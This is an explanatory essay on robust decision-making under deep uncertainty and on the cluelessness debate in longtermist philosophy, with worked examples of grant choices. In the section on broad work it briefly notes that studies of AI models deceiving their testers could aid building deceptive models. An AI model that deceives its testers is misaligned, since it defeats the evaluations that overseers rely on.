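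Lempert and colleagues also widen the definition of deep uncertainty to include disagreement about how good or bad the possible outcomes are, not just about the right model and the probabilities. A robust strategy therefore has to perform reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across many plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values.

### Scenarios and assumptions

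Before planners had fast computers, they used simpler methods for this problem, such as scenario planning, in which a group writes a few detailed stories about the future and asks what it would do in each. One set of scenarios helped South Africans discuss the end of apartheid. In "Ostrich" the government tried to carry on as before, in "Icarus" a majority government came to power quickly on promises it couldn't keep, and in "Flamingos" a black-white coalition made gradual progress. People who had never read the stories could still use the scenarios' names to argue about policy.

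However, a small set of scenarios leaves out most of what could happen. People also prefer stories centered on one dramatic event, so they tend to overlook problems that build up slowly. And scenario planning has no systematic way to compare policies.

Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and others developed at RAND, starts from an existing plan and looks for the assumptions it can't do without. Suppose a foundation pays for disease-monitoring laboratories in a poor country for five years, assuming that the government will then take over the cost. The foundation can prepare for the failure of that assumption in several ways:

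- A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold. The foundation could help officials draft a law that guarantees the laboratories' budget.
- A hedging action limits the damage if it fails. The foundation could set aside enough money for two more years of salaries.
- A signpost is an observation that warns of the need to change course. If the health ministry leaves the laboratories out of its budget in the third year, the foundation starts looking for another sponsor.

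The method depends on people noticing their own assumptions. They usually find the ones they already worry about, and may miss a combination of small errors that would ruin the plan.

### Searching for failures

Robust Decision Making, the method that Lempert and colleagues demonstrated, uses computers to find such combinations. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The planners list possible strategies, the facts they are unsure of, the ways they would measure success, and the possible relationships between all of these.
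2. They build a computer model that can produce many different futures, and run each strategy through hundreds or even millions of them.
3. They search for futures in which a promising strategy does badly, and work out what those futures have in common.
4. They revise the strategy or invent a new one, and test it in the same way.
5. They compare the strategies that remain and describe the conditions under which each would still fail.

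*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, uses flood protection as an example. After the first round of tests, planners might find an arrangement of walls that nobody had considered. They might also add futures that separate the best options more clearly, and then run the tests again.

In Robust Decision Making, leaving a future that matters out of the model is worse than including an impossible one, because planners can discard an impossible future when they notice it. Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible if no available information refutes it. A model built to forecast, by contrast, is meant to leave out futures that won't happen.

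They tried the method on the problem of how the world could grow richer over the twenty-first century without ruining its environment. Their model divided the world into a rich North and a poor South. Two of its most important uncertainties were how fast economies would grow and how fast pollution per unit of output would fall without new policies.

No fixed level of effort worked in every future. A mild policy, Slight Speed-Up, did well in all three futures that the team had adapted from an existing set of scenarios, so a group that used only those three would probably have approved it. But it failed catastrophically after small changes to the assumptions behind the worst of the three. A much more aggressive policy, Crash Effort, wasted money in futures where pollution was never a serious threat.

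The team then tried setting a target and letting governments adjust their policies to meet it. Under a strategy called No Increase, pollution per unit of output had to fall at least as fast as the economy grew. The strategy looked robust at first, so the team had the computer search for its worst case. The search started from 500 random points and produced 1,502 futures. The team threw out 837 because their population figures for 2050 were implausible, then searched the other 665 for the one in which the strategy failed worst.

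In the worst future, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and governments that insisted on the target wrecked the South's economy. This future was far-fetched in some ways, since the South's economy would otherwise have grown by 7.5% a year and the environment could absorb nearly ten times today's pollution. But the strategy could also fail when costs were only about three times their historical level. Critics of strict environmental rules had long warned of this kind of failure.

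The next version, Safety Valve, kept the target but relaxed it whenever the yearly cost passed 1% of a region's income. It did about as well as No Increase in most futures and much better where growth was fast and pollution was hard to cut. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, recommended the same mechanism for climate policy, to ensure that emissions fall without the cuts becoming too expensive.

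Safety Valve could still fail, for example where cutting pollution was expensive and later governments responded poorly to environmental damage. Lempert and colleagues stopped revising before they had eliminated every failure, and described those that remained so that policymakers could see the risks of not guarding against them.

The study was a demonstration and made no policy recommendations. The model was simple, and RAND experts stood in for the governments, companies and campaigners who would take part in a real decision. A search can find only the failures that its model can represent, so it does not directly protect against outcomes that nobody has thought of.

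### Three grants and several rules

Even after a thorough search, planners need a rule for choosing among strategies that do well in different futures. Suppose a foundation can fund only one of three grants and can't agree on the probabilities of three futures. Grants A and B are targeted, and grant C is broad. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Grant | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Lowest result | Largest regret |
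|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (targeted) | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| B (targeted) | 5 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| C (broad) | 40 | 35 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Regret is the gap between what a choice yields in a given future and what the best choice for that future would have yielded:

regret = best result available in that future − result of the chosen grant

In future 2, the best grant is B, which yields 60. A yields 10 there, so its regret is 50. This is A's largest regret, since A is the best grant in future 1 and falls 30 short of the best in future 3. B's largest regret is 95, in future 1, where it yields 5 and A yields 100. C's largest regret is 60, also in future 1.

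The minimax regret rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is A. The rule counts missed gains as well as losses, and not choosing A would mean missing a large gain in future 1. The choice may still seem odd for a rule that people associate with caution, because A achieves nothing in future 3.

A foundation that insists on at least 30 units in every future has to choose C, and one that wants the best worst-case result would also choose C. The required level matters, though. If it were 50 units, A would meet it in future 1, B in future 2, and C in no future.

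The choice of strategy also depends on how regret is measured. Lempert and colleagues describe a second version that divides each regret by the best result available in that future. They reason that falling $100 short matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1,000,000. On this measure, A's largest regret is 100%, because it yields none of the 30 units available in future 3. B's is 95% and C's is 60%, so C is now the choice under the rule.

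Dividing the money can produce a smaller maximum regret than any single grant. If results are proportional to spending, an even split between A and C yields 70, 22.5 and 15 units in the three futures. The regrets are 30, 37.5 and 15, so the maximum falls to 37.5. Giving two thirds to A and one third to B lowers the maximum to about 33 but yields less than 2 units in future 3. Minimax regret can therefore rank a mixture of targeted bets above broad work, even when the mixture is nearly useless in one of the futures.

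These rules suit some funders better than others. Lempert and colleagues note that an entrepreneur who will risk a lot for great wealth may care more about the few futures with huge gains than about doing acceptably in the rest. A small donor in a field full of cautious donors could reasonably think the same way, because their grants already cover the futures in which hers fails. Ord rejects minimising regret altogether.

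### Waiting for a signpost

A plan that can change may do better. Suppose the foundation gives half its money to C now, waits until a signpost shows which future is coming, and then gives the other half to the best grant for that future. This plan yields 70, 47.5 and 30 units in the three futures. Its largest regret is 30 and it never yields less than 30 units, so it does well by both rules.

The advantage depends on the second half of the money being almost as useful later as it would be now. If waiting reduces its effect by more than 15%, the plan's largest regret rises above 37.5, the largest regret of the even split. Any reduction lowers the result in future 3 below 30. Waiting is most attractive when the signpost comes early and is reliable, and when the work doesn't need a long lead time.

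Lempert and colleagues expect robust strategies to be adaptive in many cases, because people in the future will also make decisions and will know more. A good plan leaves them with useful options. But someone has to act on a signpost when it appears. A government that has promised to relax a target when costs pass 1% of income may find that industry exaggerates its costs. A foundation whose staff have spent years on a programme may explain away a warning that it should end. A warning can also arrive too late, as Ord fears it will with transformative AI.

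### Where the appeal of robustness comes from

The rule that picked C is a form of robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso define this in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011) as deciding what outcome would be good enough and choosing the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examined whether people making long-term policy should follow such a rule. They explain that it is attractive because the evidence may be compatible with many sets of probabilities, and the policy that looks best on one set may look disastrous on others. This is a difficulty for the philosopher John Broome's view that climate policymakers should make their best guess at the probabilities and then maximise expected value.

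Mogensen and Thorstad compare these sets to the members of a committee, each with a definite opinion about how likely everything is. Broome's advice amounts to following one member. Some rival rules are hardly better, such as the one that judges each policy only by the member who expects the least from it. Robust satisficing uses every member's opinion and favours the policy that the largest share of members find acceptable.

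Their main challenge is about how to measure that share. Suppose some members put the chance of a great-power war at 20% and others at 60%. To say which group is larger, we have to give each a weight. If the weights express how likely each group is to be right, they are probabilities too, and they imply a single chance of war. With a quarter of the weight on 20% and three quarters on 60%, for example, that chance is 50%. The foundation could then maximise expected value, and the rule would seem sensible only because it implicitly relied on the precise probabilities that its supporters say nobody has.

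Mogensen and Thorstad reply in part that when evidence is thin, the most reasonable state of mind may be the committee's whole range of opinion, with no single member being right. The weights would then measure how widely a policy is acceptable, not any member's chance of being correct. But researchers in this field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist.

The reply is weaker still when planners count futures instead of sets of probabilities, as they usually do in Robust Decision Making. Only one future will happen, so weights on futures look much like ordinary probabilities. Counting the futures in which a grant reaches 30 units ranks the grants as if each future had a one-in-three chance and the foundation cared only about reaching 30.

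This challenge doesn't undermine the choice of C in the table, because C reaches 30 in every future and so passes the test whatever the probabilities are. It matters when every strategy fails in some futures, which is normal in a large computer search. Preferring a strategy that succeeds in 700,000 futures out of a million to one that succeeds in a different 600,000 makes sense only if the futures have roughly equal weight.

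### Why settle for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a planner should look for acceptable strategies instead of the one that the largest share of the committee considers best. They answer with a comparison to elections.

Robust satisficing works like an election in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, not just their favorite. Suppose 60% of the committee prefers a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40% prefers a tax alone. If each member has one vote, the combined policy wins. But if someone splits it into two versions, one with larger subsidies, and its supporters divide evenly between them, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins, although nobody has changed their mind about it. If members could vote for every policy they found acceptable, most supporters of one combined version would also vote for the other, and the split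 would do no harm.

The defence requires a fixed standard of what is acceptable. Regret doesn't provide one, because it depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the foundation with three grants hears about a fourth, D, which yields nothing in futures 1 and 2 and 70 in future 3. A's regret in future 3 rises from 30 to 70, while C's largest regret is still 60. The minimax regret rule now picks C instead of A, even though D has the largest regret of all and the foundation would never fund it. If the foundation instead required at least 30 units in every future, it would pick C with or without D on the list.

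Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold to the regret measures in the RAND report. Lempert and colleagues chose regret partly because decision-makers don't want their choice to look foolish later compared with the alternatives they had. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that irrelevant options don't change the choice. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophes. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe.

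A fixed threshold needs a justification, because the choice can change how the three grants compare. A threshold of 50, for example, removes C's advantage entirely. Some problems have a natural threshold, such as enough food to prevent famine, but the value of the next thousand years has no obvious one.

Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict. Other voting methods may be better than the two they compare. There is also no long-run record showing that robust satisficing leads to good decisions. Some studies have looked at how planners use and perceive the RAND tools, but the policies are meant to work over decades or centuries. For now, they think the case for robust satisficing has to rest mainly on whether it seems reasonable in itself.

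### A hundred climate models

A preprint from July 2026 suggests that a strategy that has to work in many futures need not be modest. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied the minimax regret rule to how fast the world should cut its carbon dioxide emissions.

Economists disagree about how to model this question. Rennels and colleagues combined five projections of population, income and emissions, two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions, and five models of the damage from warming, which gave them 100 versions of the world. They worked out the best path of emission cuts for each version, then tested each path in all 100.

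The robust path, the one with the smallest maximum regret, ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths take longer, and 30% don't get there until after 2100. When the researchers gave all 100 versions equal probability, the path with the highest average welfare ended net emissions nearly thirty years later than the robust path.

The robust path lowers peak warming most in the bad cases. Across all combinations of path and version, peak warming averages 2.6°C above pre-industrial levels and ranges from 1.8°C to 5°C. With the robust path, it averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C.

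Fast cuts do well because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. In the worst cases, it causes about fifteen times as much. Most of the greatest regrets arise in versions where warming permanently slows economic growth, so the losses accumulate year after year.

Rennels and colleagues checked whether the result depended on worst cases by choosing the path with the lowest average regret instead. That path is nearly the same until 2050, when it also reaches zero. The best attainable welfare in each version does not depend on the path being tested, so if the versions are weighted equally, the path with the lowest average regret also has the highest average welfare among the 100 candidates. But when they searched beyond those candidates for the highest average welfare, they found the much slower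 path. Some of the thirty-year gap may therefore come from the limited list of candidates rather than from aversion to regret.

The study also explores the costs of cutting emissions much less thoroughly than it explores the damage from warming. Its two cost models differ only in whether the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits after 2050 or only after 2100. It averages over other uncertainty about costs. In the RAND study, very high costs made No Increase fail, so a wider range of cost models might make fast cuts look more regrettable. The candidate paths also never change as people learn more. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

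Even so, the study shows that when doing too little could be far worse than doing too much, the strategy that holds up best across many futures may involve large, early spending.

### The weight of extreme cases

Critics of regret rules object that a single extreme future can determine the choice. Suppose someone adds to the original three futures a fourth in which A and B yield nothing and C yields 70. A's largest regret rises to 70 and C's remains 60, so the foundation has to switch from A to C, even if everyone agrees that the new future has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

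Lempert and colleagues concede in a footnote that minimax regret can be too sensitive to unlikely events with large consequences. They also mention that when a group uses it, a view held by one person can count as much as a view held by a hundred, and members can influence the choice by misreporting their beliefs.

Their own method avoids the worst of this because it doesn't apply the rule mechanically. They look for strategies with small regret in a wide range of futures, then show policymakers the futures in which the best candidate fails. The policymakers can decide that a particular failure is too unlikely to worry about. In the example, they could keep A and accept a large regret in the fourth future.

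Counting the futures in which a strategy is acceptable also prevents one extreme case from determining the choice. But it gives extreme cases too little weight, since a narrow miss and the end of civilisation each count as one failure. A foundation that worries about extinction would need to treat the worst failures separately, for instance by ruling out any strategy that makes them more likely and then counting the futures in which each remaining strategy is acceptable.

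The objection is therefore strong against minimax regret as a complete decision rule, but much weaker against using regret to find where a plan is vulnerable.

### Choosing which futures to include

A deeper objection is that dismissing a future as too unlikely is itself a judgement about probability. Planners who say they can do without probabilities still have to decide which futures to test, because if they excluded none, every strategy would fail in some future and the method would not help them choose. When the RAND team discarded futures in which the South had fewer than 7 billion or more than 15 billion people in 2050, it in effect gave those futures a probability close to zero.

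The choice of strategy can also depend on how planners divide up the possibilities. If they split one future into ten slightly different versions, any rule that counts or averages futures gives it ten times the weight. Minimax regret avoids this problem, because ten copies of a future have the same largest regret as one, but it is the rule most affected by adding or removing an extreme future. In the climate study, a reader who rejects the damage model in which warming permanently slows growth would want to remove a fifth of the 100 versions, including those that produce most of the greatest regrets. Deciding whether to keep them requires judging how credible that model is.

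The objection is correct, but the method keeps much of its value. People can often agree on what is possible when they can't agree on precise odds. One demographer might give a world population of 12 billion in 2100 a 10% chance and another might give it 40%, yet both could agree that planners should consider it and ignore a population of 100 billion. This kind of disagreement would make an expected value calculation contentious from the start, but planners could still search for a plan's weak points.

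Lempert and colleagues think probabilities are more useful late in an analysis, after the search has reduced a long list of uncertainties to the few that affect the choice. Planners can then ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. With the three grants, for instance, they could ask how likely future 1 must be for A to be the better choice.

An earlier RAND study, which Mogensen and Thorstad use as their main illustration, did this for climate policy. David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. From a huge number of possible futures, they selected 1,611 and identified the five uncertain factors that mattered most. They then mapped which policy was better for different probabilities that climate change would do great damage and that new technologies would become cheaper or better understood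 as more people adopted them.

The combination did better than the tax alone whenever both probabilities were moderate or large. People could therefore support the combination without agreeing on whether the probabilities were moderate or large, and anyone who thought one of them was very small would know which claim to dispute.

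## Whether anyone can tell which actions help in the long run

Planners looking for a strategy that does well in many futures need a list of futures to test. The most sceptical people on the wide side think any such list would leave out most of what matters, because the future could branch in ways nobody has thought of. If so, it may be impossible to tell whether an action helps or harms overall, a problem known as cluelessness.

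### Effects that cancel out and effects that don't

James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, too small to tell us which acts are right. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who raids a village but spares a pregnant woman on a whim. The woman is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Saving or killing one person changes who is born in every later generation. Much smaller acts can do the same, since a delay of a few minutes can change which child a couple conceives.

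Hilary Greaves answered part of this question in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping an old woman across the road might, through a chain of small delays, lead to the birth of a tyrant. But so might leaving her on the kerb, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. Greaves argues that in such cases we can give the two possibilities equal probability, so that they cancel out and we can choose based on the foreseeable benefit.

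Unforeseeable effects cancel out only in expectation. Suppose a good deed brings 10 units of foreseeable benefit and also has 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit. Those effects will typically add up to about 100 units, for better or worse, so their total will usually be larger than the foreseeable benefit. But their expected total is zero, so the deed's expected value is still 10.

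If each effect instead has a 50.5% chance of being good, together they add 100 units in expectation, ten times the foreseeable benefit, while a 49.5% chance would subtract the same amount. Greaves thinks many important decisions are like this. A charity that hands out bed nets saves children and so changes the size of a population. More people might strain a country's resources, or they might bring more ideas and trade. These are systematic reasons that would apply to thousands of similar programmes, and the reasons on one side don't mirror those on the other. Nobody knows how to weigh them, and nothing justifies treating them as exactly equal. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

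### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) adds, in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, that people haven't conceived of many of the futures that matter and conceive of others only in outline, a condition he calls unawareness. For example, "Civilisation survives and settles space" covers a vast number of worlds, some wonderful and some horrific. Anyone who gives that description a value is averaging over worlds they can't describe.

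He then argues that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value. If she understands the consequences too coarsely, she has no grounds for expecting this of either action. He thinks everyone's understanding is that coarse when the consequences include the whole future, and he concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni doesn't ask for proof or a formal model. He accepts that there are reasons in favour of many actions, but denies that the balance of reasons favours any of them.

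Suppose a donor is considering a campaign for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. If she cares about the very long run, the project's effect on the climate over the next hundred years matters much less than its effect on the chances of war, dictatorship and extinction, which it could change in many ways she hasn't thought of. Her unawareness is "determinative" because whether the campaign is good or bad overall depends on the possibilities she is missing. Someone choosing a present for a friend is also unaware of many possible effects, but those effects hardly matter for the purpose of the present.

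The donor can't assume that the unknown harms and benefits cancel out. Past technologies give her some reason to expect that the unforeseen harms will be larger than the unforeseen benefits. But people may notice arguments for inaction more readily than arguments for action, in which case she has probably overlooked more benefits than harms. She has no good way to weigh these two reasons against each other.

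DiGiovanni's historical evidence is a set of cases in which a new consideration reversed a project's apparent value. Early warnings about superhuman AI seemed clearly good, but they may have encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it. Telling people that farm animals are intelligent seems kind, but if shoppers switch from pork to chicken, many more animals suffer. If people keep finding such reversals, there are probably more they haven't found. The cases show how fragile these judgements are, but not that the warnings did harm overall, since on DiGiovanni's view nobody can tell.

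### Why a small improvement doesn't help

DiGiovanni represents this state of mind with imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. The set is like the committee in the earlier discussion of robust satisficing. Each assignment gives an action a different expected value, so the action has a range of expected values.

Suppose a grant's net effect, compared with doing nothing, lies between −20 and +30.

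| Option | Value according to the most hostile member | Value according to the most favourable member |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Make the grant | −20 | 30 |
| Make the grant with a small improvement | −19 | 31 |

Under the maximality rule, a person should prefer one option to another only if every member of the committee gives it a higher expected value. If every member thinks the improvement adds one unit, the improved grant is better than the original. But neither version is better than, worse than, or exactly as good as doing nothing. The improvement would have to be worth more than 20 units before every member preferred the grant to doing nothing.

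If the grant and doing nothing had been exactly tied, a single unit would have broken the tie. So the sceptic doesn't need to make the implausible claim that the good and bad effects balance perfectly.

DiGiovanni thinks the evidence neither favours any point in this range nor makes all the points equally likely, so a funder can't simply use the average, 5. This differs from a margin of error, which a scientist reports when they think there is a true figure, probably near the middle.

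Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* had already used the maximality rule to question the priorities of effective altruists. It argued that many of their rankings are hard to reconcile with the rule because indirect effects are so important and so obscure. The rule causes no trouble when ranges are narrow. For example, a grant worth between 5 and 30 is better than nothing at every value in that range. Much of the dispute is therefore about how wide the ranges should be.

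### Whether broad work escapes the problem

People who expect a wide future often favour broad work, but such work can do harm as well as good in ways no one foresaw. DiGiovanni separates the question of whether achieving such a project's aim would be good for the whole future from the question of whether the project itself would advance that aim, once all its side effects are counted.

Even research, which looks safest because it seems only to add knowledge, can do harm. A study of how AI models deceive their testers could help someone build a more deceptive model. Research also draws people away from other work. If a new programme is worth 10 units but its staff would otherwise have done work worth 12, the programme does harm overall. A funder who decides to learn more before acting is still choosing an action with long-run effects.

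Capacity building means accumulating money, skilled people and influence for later use. A movement might later back a mistaken cause, or the people it trains might join companies that make the world more dangerous. A funder who can't tell whether her own best project helps has the same trouble judging the projects her successors would choose, so supporters of capacity building are counting on those successors to understand the problem much better than she does.

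Keeping options open usually means preventing extinction or a permanent dictatorship. This is good for the future as a whole only if later generations use their options well enough. They might spread factory farming to other planets or create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer. A donor who is unsure whether survival would be good could focus on preventing dictatorship, but almost anything that changes the chance of a dictatorship also changes the chance of extinction. For example, a treaty that divides power among more countries might make a catastrophic war more likely. Projects meant to prevent extinction can also increase the risk of it, for instance if a laboratory that collects dangerous viruses to prepare vaccines lets one escape.

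Broad work could backfire, but so could any action, so that possibility alone doesn't refute it. A sceptic has to claim that the harms are large enough to make it unclear whether the work helps overall. Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, has given some historical evidence against this claim. He suggests that an altruist in 1800 could have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection, good institutions and wisdom were worth promoting, and would probably have been right.

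The sceptic can reply that we know only how those things have turned out so far, and that the next million years may be nothing like the last two centuries. This is a strong reply to someone who wants to improve the next million years, but a weaker one to someone who cares mainly about the next two hundred.

### Unawareness as ordinary uncertainty

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill treat unawareness as a form of ordinary uncertainty. Every model of the future is coarse, and in their view, not having thought of finer distinctions among the possibilities is much like not knowing which possibility will come about. Either kind of ignorance can make a decision turn out badly without making it irrational given what the person knew at the time. They accept that a longtermist in the Middle Ages would probably have overlooked the value of science and might have tried to spread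 Christianity by force.

They suggest including a catch-all possibility that stands for everything one hasn't thought of. If the catch-all has probability q and value c, and the known possibilities have an average value of k, then

expected value = (1 − q) × k + q × c

Suppose k is 10. If q is 10%, the action is worth taking as long as c is above −90, so a funder hardly needs to think about the unknown. If q is 90%, c has to be above about −1.1, so the decision depends almost entirely on c, which the formula doesn't supply.

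Some philosophers of unawareness propose estimating c from past surprises in similar cases. A railway company can do this because it has records of overruns on earlier projects, but nobody has a record of how actions turned out over a million years. Greaves and MacAskill are right that ignorance alone doesn't make a choice irrational, but a funder who wants to use their method still needs some basis for c.

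### Trusting judgement in familiar cases

DiGiovanni thinks unawareness undermines judgements about the long run without making everyday decisions impossible. Someone eating a sandwich might have overlooked a reason why it will kill her, but he argues that she understands how food affects the body and that people have eaten countless similar meals safely. He is happy to trust people's judgement where they understand the mechanisms and have succeeded consistently. He thinks neither condition holds for effects on the whole future.

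Good forecasters can predict political events they only partly understand, which complicates the case for doubting that anyone can tell which actions help in the long run. DiGiovanni answers that the end date of a war depends on familiar kinds of human behaviour, while the effect of an AI law on the chance of a permanent dictatorship by machines depends on things nobody has ever observed.

People already learn from imperfect comparisons when they forecast politics. Michael Dickens, whose essay was shortlisted in a 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, thinks they can do the same for the far future, only less well. DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree, but argues that as understanding gets worse, the range of values widens until any ranking becomes arbitrary.

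In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, another shortlisted essay, Jim Buhler objects that it is unclear when we understand a decision well enough to trust a best guess and when we have to suspend judgement. Some cases are still clear, but many of the projects that interest funders, such as a law meant to prevent pandemics for fifty years, are not.

### Whether it depends on one theory of belief

Tremlett and Aldred announced the competition in June 2026 in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*. In the comments, a reader with the username Arepo objected that DiGiovanni never shows why people shouldn't use their best-guess probabilities. Arepo argued that feeling arbitrary is no reason to reject a number, especially when every alternative is just as arbitrary. Arepo also said that best guesses work well in the short run, and was content to give completely unknown effects an expected value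 of zero.

DiGiovanni answered that choosing one precise number over many others for no reason is a serious fault, and that lacking an alternative is a poor defence of a method. He also rejected setting the expected value of unknown consequences at zero. He argued that someone who discovers a new possible consequence should revise what she expects of those still unknown, and that her new estimate has no reason to be exactly zero.

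This disagreement can change which grants a funder makes. Someone who thinks rational people always have precise probabilities believes that any two options can be compared. She will replace the range from −20 to +30 with a single number, such as 3, and make the grant.

She still has to worry about how good her evidence is. Suppose an entrepreneur wants to found an AI company to improve the next million years, and pays a think tank to study the idea. The think tank describes five scenarios, and four turn out well. If these were a random sample of possible futures, and every proportion of good futures had been equally likely beforehand, there would be an 89% chance that most futures are good. But the analysts described the futures they could imagine, for a client who was hoping for good news, so he learns very little from the study. He can see this without a theory of imprecise probabilities,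 but the theory matters for what he does next, because someone with precise probabilities will act even if those probabilities favor acting only very slightly.

### The winning critiques

*Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the competition drew 76 essays. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who works for Macroscopic Ventures, which funded the prizes. They had not significantly changed their minds, and they declined to award a special prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution. This is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was judging critiques of his own work and Mogensen had defended similar ideas. The judges' specific objections are more informative.

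Elliott Thornley won first prize with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. He accepts the argument's premises for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows. Suppose a funder is so unsure whether a claim is true that her probabilities for it range from 0.5% to 99.5%. The table shows how many lives she would expect to save with each of four options.

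| Option | Claim has a 0.5% chance | 50% chance | 99.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 people if the claim is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 people if the claim is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one person for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin to choose between the first two | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Neither bet is better than saving one person on every probability, but tossing a coin to choose between them is. So even a very clueless funder can be justified in preferring one action to another. Thornley points out that, more generally, under standard assumptions, if an action isn't the best on any of the funder's probabilities, some random mixture of the other actions is better on all of them. He recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one set of probabilities the funder finds reasonable. In practice, this is close to picking a reasonable set and maximising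 expected value.

Hopeless actions are harder to identify than Thornley first thought. He had argued that giving exactly $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation could never be best, because no amount of reflection would make it better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. A commenter noted that giving $5 might tie with them. Thornley conceded that his test doesn't work. The remaining test, whether ideal reflection could ever rank the action first or joint first, is harder to apply.

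Clifton liked the argument but thought it gave very weak support to the actions it permits. One reasonable set of probabilities might favour staying at a relatively responsible AI company, while another favours leaving to campaign for a pause, and each choice might look terrible under the other set. He also disliked the coin toss, because once the coin has landed the funder no longer prefers the resulting bet to saving one person. Thornley's example refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it doesn't help a foundation choose between two serious proposals when each is best on some reasonable view.

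Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, attacks the maximality rule. It gives one dissenting member of the committee a veto. Consider an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a group of beings from being tortured for life. Under the rule, it is no better than doing nothing. Vinding wants justification to come in degrees. As a simple example, if an action's value ranges from a low figure L below zero to a high figure H above it, then

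degree of justification = (L + H) / (H − L)

The score runs from −1 to 1. The grant worth between −20 and +30 scores 10/50, or 0.2. The small improvement raises its score to 12/50, or 0.24.

In the comments on Vinding's essay, DiGiovanni sympathized somewhat with the criticism of the rule but thought the problem would return. He saw no reason to believe that the high end of a range is further from zero than the low end. If the grant's low end might just as well be −35, its score becomes about −0.08, and the recommendation reverses. Clifton added that Vinding's way of comparing two actions can reverse their ranking when the same background effects are added to both. Vinding replied that this may be acceptable, since the method compares total outcomes.

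Vinding would fund research that improves our estimates, and flexible resources such as savings and capable people. He thinks the arguments for these are stronger than the arguments against, partly because both let people act on considerations nobody has discovered yet. DiGiovanni answered that their side effects, such as changing the chance that some group locks in its power, could still outweigh everything else. Vinding thinks large and uncertain side effects weaken the case but don't remove it. He also suggests that past reversals have affected specific large-scale projects more often than modest efforts to learn and save. A systematic count of past reversals would help test this.

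### What a funder could do if the sceptic is right

The funder could set aside the effects she is clueless about and compare actions by the rest, an approach Sylvester Kollin and colleagues (2025) developed under the name "bracketing." Suppose bed nets are worth 10 units to children alive today and somewhere between −1,000 and +1,000 to everyone who comes later. If she counts everything, she can't rank the nets against doing nothing. If she sets aside the later effects, the nets are worth 10. She sets those effects aside because they give her no usable reason either way, not because she claims they cancel out.

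The result depends on how she divides the consequences. If she groups each child with all of that child's descendants, she is clueless about every group and has nothing to compare. *Bottom-up bracketing*, a joint second-prize winner written under the name Impartial Partially, proposes dividing the consequences by person, because what ultimately matters is how things go for individuals. On this view, a funder should prefer an action that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

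According to Aldred and Tremlett, the essay moved DiGiovanni towards this version, but he doubts it would guide many choices. Bed nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we can't tell whether the good outweighs the bad. Mogensen raised a problem with identifying the individuals. If we invent a name for whoever would be worse off under an action, somebody always has a complaint.

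Some entrants argued that effects we have no information about shouldn't influence our decisions. DiGiovanni replied that the troublesome effects are ones we have conflicting information about.

A funder can also rely on values that don't require adding up consequences across the whole future. DiGiovanni writes in his summary, *Cluelessness*, that his argument threatens only impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values, and that honesty and compassion can still guide people. He therefore rejects the suggestion that we may as well carry on as if we weren't clueless. If he is right and a foundation keeps spending on speculative plans for the far future, it neglects people it could have predictably helped.

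Such a funder could still fund work on catastrophes. She can foresee that an engineered pandemic would kill people who are alive now. But she would have to justify pandemic defences by the deaths they are likely to prevent in the coming decades, without counting the trillions of people who might live later.

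## How much human history could have gone differently

If histories usually converge, most of an action's unforeseen effects will fade, so cluelessness matters less. The past is the best available evidence of how often histories converge.

Human history contains near misses. On 15 February 1933, Giuseppe Zangara fired at President-elect Franklin Roosevelt from about 25 feet away. Zangara was standing on a wobbly bench, and a woman sharing it jostled it and spoiled his aim. If he had killed Roosevelt, John Nance Garner would have become president a few weeks later. The 1930s would surely have been different, but it is much harder to say whether the difference would have grown or shrunk by now.

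### Who gets born

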